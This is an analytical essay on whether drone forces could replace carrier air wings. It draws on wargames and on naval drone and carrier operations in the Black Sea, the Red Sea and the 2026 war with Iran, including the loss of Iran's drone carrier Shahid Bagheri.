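| Hudson Institute | Attack on an invasion fleet; wargames and modelling | Uncrewed launchers work best with 16 to 32 missiles | Added to crewed ships, submarines and aircraft |
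| CNAS, 2026 | Chinese fleet within 80 kilometres of Taiwan; calculations | 100 drones and 50 missiles damage about ten ships | Launched from land, alongside missiles and mines |

In the best-known war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, reported in CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most versions but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* puts American losses at two carriers, 10 to 20 other warships and 200 to 400 aircraft in three weeks of fighting.

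Those losses are good evidence that knowledgeable people expected carriers to be in serious danger near Taiwan. They don't show that drones would have done better, because no version of the game replaced the carriers with a drone force on the same budget. CSIS ran the game in 2022 and had to guess what both sides would have by 2026, so its results reflect what seemed likely before most of the drones and drone vessels described here existed.

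In the same game, China lost 52 major warships and 90 per cent of its amphibious fleet. An invasion fleet has many ships, but they have to gather in a small area and go to beaches that the defenders can predict. These losses fit the salvo model, in which large numbers do little to protect ships that the enemy can easily find.

More recent games at the Hudson Institute, with American, Australian and Japanese officers, also suggested that China could overwhelm American destroyers and hit carriers, even well into a war. The more useful finding for designing a drone force was that vessels with more than 32 missiles were easier to detect, worth attacking with more missiles, and had trouble firing all their own before they came under attack. If a navy spread 480 missiles across vessels carrying 16 each, losing one vessel would remove about 3 per cent of its missiles. The loss would be about 7 per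 cent with 32 on each vessel and 20 per cent with 96. That favours small vessels, provided they carry enough missiles to get through a target's defences.

Clark's article doesn't give the number of games Hudson ran or its assumption about how well the enemy could find the vessels. Judging by the salvo model, that assumption could decide the result. The finding also concerns missile launchers, so it is little help in deciding how many aircraft to put on one ship, since aircraft need a deck, fuel and repairs that missiles in tubes do not.

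Pettyjohn and Campbell, of the think tank CNAS, set out a plan for Taiwan to defend itself with drones and calculated what one attack might achieve, without running a wargame. They assumed 100 drones like the Shahed, with fairly low reliability, and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles without GPS or updates in flight. Together these would damage about ten ships, but the drones alone would hit only two or three.

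That is roughly one ship hit for every 40 drones, a much worse rate than the one in five assumed in the earlier cost example. At $50,000 a drone, each hit would cost about $2 million, still far less than the price of a warship. The missiles would do most of the damage, hitting about one ship for every seven fired. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that drones help the missiles by drawing the defenders' fire, but they give no figure for missiles alone, so it is impossible to tell how much the drones add. China's navy has more than 140 large warships, and damaging that many would take about 14 such attacks, even if no ship was hit twice.

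The plan also relies on Taiwan's geography. Defenders could launch drones from trucks hidden in cities and forests, and the fleet would have to come to them. Pettyjohn and Campbell say that unless American troops were already on the island, they would need longer-range drones, which would cost more, so there would be fewer of them. A command ship would also need these longer-range drones.

A fair test would give a carrier group and a drone force the same budget, including supply ships and replacements, and send each against the same enemy in several different places. In *Carriers and Amphibs*, Kuehn (2020) thinks that carriers are now best suited to policing sea lanes in less dangerous waters, but he warns against replacing something proven with something unproven. His example, which also shows why a fair test matters, is the American airman Billy Mitchell, who declared battleships almost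 obsolete in the 1920s after bombing one that was damaged, at anchor and had nobody aboard.

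## What drones and carriers have done in war since 2022

Several campaigns since 2022 have tested parts of the claim that drone swarms could replace carrier air wings, though no war has allowed a direct comparison between a carrier and a drone force built to replace it. In the Black Sea, Ukraine used drone boats to drive back Russia's much larger fleet. In the Red Sea, the Houthis of Yemen attacked US carriers with cheap drones and missiles for more than a year. In the war with Iran, aircraft from US carriers flew at close to full effort, and Iran lost the first drone carrier to serve in a war, a converted merchant ship.

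### The Black Sea

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its Black Sea Fleet blockaded Ukraine's ports. Ukraine had hardly any navy and soon scuttled its only frigate. Its first major success at sea came that April, when two Neptune missiles fired from the coast sank the Russian cruiser Moskva.

Drone boats then carried out many of the attacks. The best known, the Magura V5, is about 18 feet long, sits very low in the water and carries around 700 pounds of explosives. An operator ashore steers it by video over a satellite link. Ukrainian crews usually sent several at one ship at night, so that later boats could strike where an earlier one had opened the hull. They sank a missile corvette, a landing ship and a new patrol ship this way in about five weeks in early 2024. These attacks required careful coordination, which the operators provided, so the boats were not a swarm.

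Ukraine has since used drone boats against aircraft. On the last day of 2024, a Magura carrying anti-aircraft missiles shot down a Russian helicopter, and Ukraine says similar boats shot down two Su-30 fighters in May 2025. Russian aircraft had been among the most effective defenses against drone boats, so the ability to shoot back is a real improvement. But the boats can only fight aircraft that come close, while an air wing's fighters can intercept an attack hundreds of miles away. Ukraine also said in December 2025 that an underwater drone had hit a submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, but Russia denied it.

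Ukraine's campaign forced Russia to move much of its fleet out of occupied Crimea and spend heavily on defences against drone boats, according to The Aviationist (2026). Many of the ships went to Novorossiysk, about 180 nautical miles east of Sevastopol. Merchant ships have carried grain from Odesa since August 2023 without Russia's permission. Ukraine's cruise missile strikes on ships and headquarters in Sevastopol also contributed to these results, alongside the drone boats.

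Ukraine made the western Black Sea too dangerous for Russian warships, which strategists usually call sea denial. Rear Admiral Trinque's phrase for this, "sea control without a navy", slightly overstates it, because Russian ships farther east kept launching cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and Ukraine never controlled the air over the sea.

Geography helped Ukraine a great deal. Novorossiysk is about 320 nautical miles from Odesa in a straight line, less than a third of the distance at which the US Navy wants its carrier drones to strike. Turkey closed its straits to both sides' warships, so Russia could not bring in ships from its other fleets. Ukraine's operators, workshops and stocks of boats were all on land. A command ship would have to carry these or do without.

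The boats also depended on Starlink, a satellite network that Ukraine did not own. In 2022 a group of them failed to reach the Russian fleet because Starlink did not work near Crimea. Elon Musk later said that SpaceX had refused a request to turn it on there. Ukraine found ways around the problem, but it had years to do so and could build new boats between attempts.

### The Red Sea

The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in November 2023. They used one-way attack drones, drone boats, cruise missiles and anti-ship ballistic missiles, a weapon nobody had fired in combat before. The US Navy kept a carrier in the region for much of the next 18 months.

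None of these weapons hit an American warship. The closest known call came in January 2024, when a cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer Gravely before the ship's automatic gun shot it down. By the Navy's count, the USS Dwight D. Eisenhower's strike group fired 155 Standard missiles, the main air defence weapon of American destroyers, and its aircraft fired nearly 60 air-to-air missiles. At roughly $2 million each, the Standard missiles alone cost more than $300 million, and some of their targets were drones worth tens of thousands of dollars.

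This is good evidence that a carrier group can survive a long campaign of drones and missiles from a poorly equipped enemy, and that the defence is expensive. We can learn little from it about how a carrier group would fare against a large salvo, because the Houthis mostly fired a few weapons at a time. They also had no navy, few long-range sensors and no satellites of their own to track a moving carrier.

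The carriers did much less bombing there than they later did against Iran. The Eisenhower's aircraft dropped or fired 420 weapons at surface targets in about seven months, or two a day. Air Wing 9 flew just over 200 direct combat sorties from the Lincoln in 2024, Task & Purpose reports. The same wing flew nearly 4,000 from the same ship in 40 days in 2026. The difference came mainly from the wing's orders, so a drone force that matched the 2024 figure would not have matched what a carrier can do.

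The heaviest American bombing of the Houthis came between March and May 2025, when aircraft from two carriers, along with bombers from land bases, struck more than 1,000 targets. USS Harry S. Truman lost three Super Hornets on that deployment, none of them to the enemy:

- In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, one of the Truman's own escorts, mistook one for a missile and shot it down.
- In April 2025 another slid off the ship while sailors were towing it. Officials said that the carrier had turned hard to avoid Houthi fire.
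- In May 2025 a third went over the side after a failure in the arresting gear.

All the aircrew survived. Using drones instead would have kept people out of danger, but the aircraft would probably still have been lost. A drone can roll off a deck as easily as a fighter can, and a nervous crew may be quicker to shoot at an unidentified drone than at an aircraft that might have people in it. A force that launched 200 drones a day would also give its own gunners many more chances to shoot down a friendly aircraft, as the Gettysburg did.

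American drones fared worse against the enemy. The Houthis shot down seven Reapers, worth about $30 million each, in less than six weeks in the spring of 2025. The comparison isn't like for like, because the Reapers spent hours circling over Yemen, while the Super Hornets came and went at speed with Growlers jamming for them. The losses can also count in favour of drones, since the United States lost seven aircraft over enemy territory without anyone being taken prisoner. But a navy can't treat drones as expendable for long at that price.

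The Houthis' drones were most effective against merchant ships. In June 2024 a drone boat struck the bulk carrier Tutor (The War Zone, 2026), and the ship later sank. The Houthis stopped attacking American ships under a truce in May 2025, but sank two more merchant ships in July. The aircraft carriers survived and hit their targets, but most shipping companies still avoided the Red Sea. As in the Black Sea, cheap weapons launched from land were enough to make nearby waters dangerous.

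### US carriers against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Lincoln's output in the first 40 days, while Iran was trying to hit the ship, is the best recent measure of what an air wing can do. By mid-August the Lincoln had spent 200 of its 266 days at sea in a combat zone, according to Cao (2026), in *Statement from Acting Secretary Cao*. The Navy changed the crew's meals when fresh supplies did not arrive and limited their calls home when the threat was high. The limits on calls were probably a form of emission control, which a carrier needs as much as a small command ship does.

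The naval writer Robert Farley argues in *Shooting at an Aircraft Carrier Is Not the Same as Hitting One* (2026) that Iran spent seven months making American bases across the Middle East harder to use, which left the war dependent on naval aviation. This is a strong argument for mobile airfields. It applies equally to a drone carrier if its drones can do the same work as crewed aircraft, but not to a plan like Taiwan's, which puts drones on trucks and depends on holding nearby land.

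Iran claimed several times to have hit an American carrier.

| Date | Iran's claim | American account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | Four ballistic missiles fired at the Lincoln | The missiles "didn't even come close" |
| About 6 March | Drones struck the Lincoln in the Sea of Oman | Officials had rejected similar claims |
| 25 March | Cruise missiles hit the Lincoln | Denied |
| 5 and 6 September | Ballistic missiles damaged a carrier and a destroyer, which withdrew | Both ships evaded the attacks, with no one hurt |

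US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, issued its first denial the same day, according to DW. PolitiFact found that videos of the Lincoln on fire were fake and that no credible report supported a hit. Naval Today's *US strike sets Iranian drone carrier ablaze; 30+ ships targeted so far* described the drone claim as unverified, and 19FortyFive's *Iran Says It Hit the USS Abraham Lincoln with Cruise Missiles* (2026) reported both the 25 March claim and the Navy's denial. A navy at war has reasons to hide damage, so the denials are weak evidence by themselves, and the sortie count is better evidence. A carrier with a damaged flight deck could not have kept up 100 combat flights a day, and thousands of sailors would have known about the damage.

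Less is known about the September attack. CENTCOM did not name the two ships or explain how they evaded the missiles, according to Schuler's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Tanker, Disables Two Others After Missile Attacks* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran claims missile strikes on US carrier, destroyer* (2026) reports the opposing account from Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a military force with its own navy and missile units. Speed alone could have helped the ships. A ballistic missile needs roughly ten minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres, and by then a 30-knot carrier could be anywhere in a circle of about 80 square nautical miles.

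Farley thinks Iran cannot yet put a carrier group in serious danger, because the equipment needed to find ships, track them and get past their defences costs far more than the missiles. He expects the task to become easier if China and Russia are helping Iran, as some reports say. Within days, Iran fired ballistic missiles at an American warship twice more, and the United States destroyed five Iranian tankers in reply, according to the Washington Examiner's *US says it destroyed five Iranian tankers after Navy warship targeted*. The failed attacks support the view that knowing a ship's position matters more than having missiles, but they are poor evidence that carriers would be safe from China, which has many more satellites, aircraft and missiles.

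*USS George Washington Heading Home After Combat Deployment To The Middle East* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) reports that two aircraft carriers were still operating in the Arabian Sea in December, with the blockade of Iranian ports in force. On 26 November, American aircraft fired into the stern of a bulk carrier that had ignored repeated warnings. It was the sixth ship they had disabled since July, while another 163 had turned back. Nearly all the work of a blockade therefore consists of watching ships and giving warnings that their crews believe, and drones have hardly been used for that.

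Keeping carriers there has been hard on the crews. The Ford and the Lincoln were each deployed for more than 320 days. By early December, USS George H.W. Bush had been deployed for more than eight months, and families had been preparing for as many as twelve. Drones could take over part of the blockade, and so relieve that strain, well before they could replace an air wing.

### American drones against Iran

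The United States first used one-way attack drones in combat in the opening days of the war with Iran. Task Force Scorpion Strike launched them alongside ordinary precision weapons, according to Shephard Media's *First confirmed US one‑way drone strike on Iran sharpens Pentagon UAV expansion*. By late March, crewless American speedboats were also patrolling, according to Marine Link's *US drone boats are unmanned and deployed in conflict with Iran* (2026).

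In June one of these boats, a 24-foot Corsair built by Saronic, found and picked up two soldiers whose Apache helicopter had crashed off Oman. Clark had given search and rescue as an example of work that needs crewed ships. The rescue slightly weakens his claim, although a boat that size could not rescue the crew of a sinking frigate.

The United States first attacked with sea drones on 12 July, when three Corsairs entered the naval base at Bandar Abbas and blew up at a submarine and ship maintenance site. The target was a Ghadir midget submarine of about 115 tons, which was out of the water on a maintenance gantry. The boats approached the dock from different angles, according to Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair USV Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* (2026). CENTCOM says in *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) that the strikes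 reduced Iran's ability to attack merchant ships.

The Aviationist notes that the video stops right after the explosions, so it doesn't show how much damage they did. Part of the video comes from a camera on one of the boats. Since that boat destroyed itself, it must have been sending pictures to someone, and a person could have been steering it. A drone aircraft also filmed the attack from above. The attack is therefore no evidence that the boats could have found their target under jamming or after losing contact.

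The raid shows that small drone boats can get into a defended port, as Ukraine's had done before. But by then American forces had been attacking Iran's navy and coastal defences for months. An official told USNI News that CENTCOM had run the operation directly, without the Navy or its drone task force in Bahrain. In its announcement, CENTCOM named no ship as having launched the boats, so the raid can't be counted as evidence that a command ship would work.

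The attack was also small. The boats hit one site in a round of strikes on more than 300 targets (Schogol, 2026, *US uses drone boats for first time in latest Iran strikes*). Each Corsair can carry 1,000 pounds, so the three could deliver at most 3,000 pounds, about a twelfth of what the Lincoln's aircraft had released on an average day. Saronic had built at least 300 Corsairs by May. If the Navy had loaded all of them with explosives and every one had reached a target, they would have delivered about as much weight as the Lincoln's aircraft released in eight days, but they could have hit only targets at the water's edge.

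Admiral Caudle said in April that the operations against Iran were an "early expression" of a fleet that mixes crewed and uncrewed forces (Davis 2026, *Caudle*). That description is fair if "early" means that drones still had a small role. They scouted, rescued two people and hit a few targets, while crewed aircraft flew thousands of combat sorties.

### The loss of the Shahid Bagheri

Iran began the war with a ship that looked much like the proposals for a drone carrier. The Shahid Bagheri was originally the Perarin, a container ship built in South Korea. Between 2022 and 2024 the Revolutionary Guard added an angled flight deck about 180 metres long and a ski-jump at the bow. The ship was about 240 metres long and displaced some 42,000 tons, close to the 40,000 tons that Shugart had suggested for a carrier without pilots. But it had no catapult to launch its drones, and it still had a merchant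 ship's hull.

FlightGlobal (2026) counted five helicopters and five drones on deck when the ship entered service in February 2025. Its best-established armed drone, the Mohajer-6, has a combat radius of around 200 kilometres (108 nautical miles). The ship may also have been able to launch Shaheds, which fly ten times as far but don't return. It reportedly had eight short-range anti-aircraft missiles and a few guns for its own defence. Its top speed was about 22 knots, too slow to keep up with a fast warship.

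Iran wanted the ship because it could extend the reach of its Shahed drones, according to Laird (2026) in *The IRIS Shahid Bagheri*. A Shahed has the same range from a ship as from a truck, but the ship can carry the launch point towards the Red Sea or into the Indian Ocean. Can Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, judged after the ship's unveiling that Iran's converted vessels could threaten the American naval presence in the region. But the ship had no confirmed deployments far beyond the Gulf, according to Schuler (2026) in *CENTCOM*, and when the war began it was a few kilometres off its home port, where it offered no real advantage over launching drones from shore.

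Accounts of its end seem to conflict, because American forces struck it at least twice.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 to 26 February 2026 | Satellite pictures show the ship near Bandar Abbas with an empty deck |
| 28 February | US forces hit it within hours of the start of the war, by CENTCOM's later account |
| 2 March | CENTCOM announces that strike but does not say that the ship has sunk |
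| 5 March | Satellite pictures appear to show it damaged but possibly still moving |
| 5 March, evening in Washington | Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM says that a drone carrier is on fire |
| 6 March | CENTCOM releases a video of the strike |
| 16 to 28 March | The ship lies off the coast, leaking oil |

Early reports, including Trimble's *U.S. Struck Iranian Drone Carrier In First Hours Of War* (2026), covered only the first strike, and some readers thought the ship had been destroyed. The pictures described in Janes' *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) suggest otherwise. FlightGlobal thought the ship looked undamaged in the video just before the second strike, but the footage is grainy and could easily hide light damage. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Hit Iranian Drone Carrier* (2026) reports two hits in the second strike, one amidships and one near the stern, and identifies the ship by its ski-jump,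 which no other Iranian drone carrier had. Accounts date this strike to either 5 or 6 March, probably because it was already past midnight in Iran when Cooper spoke.

Misbar's *Satellite Images Show Ongoing Oil Leak from Iranian Drone Carrier Shahid Bagheri* (2026) gives positions for the ship on 16 and 28 March that are only about 130 metres apart, barely half the ship's length. Misbar suggests that the ship changed course between those dates, but it was more likely at anchor, drifting slightly or aground. Misbar could still measure the hull and recognise the deck on 28 March.

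Most likely, the first strike damaged the Shahid Bagheri, the second put it out of action on the night of 5 March, and it never moved under its own power again. Some accounts say it sank, which could be true if it was resting on the bottom in shallow water with its deck showing, but it was still visible a month after the first strike.

The loss supports the view that a drone carrier is as easy to target as any other large ship. News organisations could follow this one with commercial satellite pictures and see that its deck was empty, so the US military must have found it easily. Iran's smaller Soleimani-class ships did little better, although they were fast 600-tonne catamarans shaped to reduce their radar reflection. US forces sank the first of the class on 3 March and set another on fire. According to Janes, only two of the class seem to have had radars for detecting aircraft, so some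 crews may have had very little warning.

On the other reading, Iran used the ship badly. It stayed in one area for weeks, close to a base that any attacker would watch. It had no fighters overhead and no effective escort, since most of Iran's major warships were in port, where American forces attacked them at the outset. In Hughes's salvo model, nearly every missile fired at the ship would have been well aimed, and it could have stopped very few. The Maritime Executive's *Farewell the Nedaja* (2026) blames the Iranian navies' losses in general on their ineptitude. Laird still considers the concept sound and easy for others to copy, but says such a ship needs a task force around it.

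Both readings can be right, and together they weaken the case for the cheapest option, a drone carrier without escorts or air support. If a drone carrier survives only with escorts, air cover and an early warning aircraft, its owner has to buy much of a carrier strike group too. The case for a dispersed force is weakened less, because Iran had put much of its naval aviation on one large ship, which Clark and the other advocates of small vessels want to avoid. But they would still have to explain why an enemy who found the 600-tonne catamarans would fail to find a frigate sending orders to drones.

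There is no public sign that the ship launched any drones during the war, so its loss does not show how they perform in combat. Misbar suggests that Iran may have cleared the deck on purpose before the attack. Janes thought Iran would have done better to spend its money on weapons for threatening nearby shipping, and events have largely supported this view. Iran lost most of its larger warships within a week, yet it went on attacking merchant ships with missiles and drones from land. As late as 29 November, US forces destroyed an Iranian drone boat that was trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

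### The campaign nobody has fought

Against a strong navy, every real success for drones in these wars came from a force that operated from a nearby coast.

| Force | Where it operated from | Opponent | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's drone boats | The coast | A Russian fleet shut into one sea | Long distances and control of the air |
| Houthi drones and missiles | The coast | The US Navy | Whether they could hit a warship |
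| American drone boats at Bandar Abbas | Not announced | An Iranian navy already beaten | Moving targets and repeated attacks |
| The Shahid Bagheri | A ship | The US Navy | Nearly everything, since it was lost before any known launch |

No navy has used drones in place of an air wing far from friendly land, against an enemy with modern warships, fighters and satellites. The drones would have to take off from ships, find a moving fleet among merchant traffic, fight their way past its aircraft and return to a deck that had moved. Their crews would then have to repair, refuel and rearm them every day for weeks while the enemy jammed their radios and hunted their supply ships. The US Navy's closest public trial, the sinking of the Simpson, did not include an opposing force.
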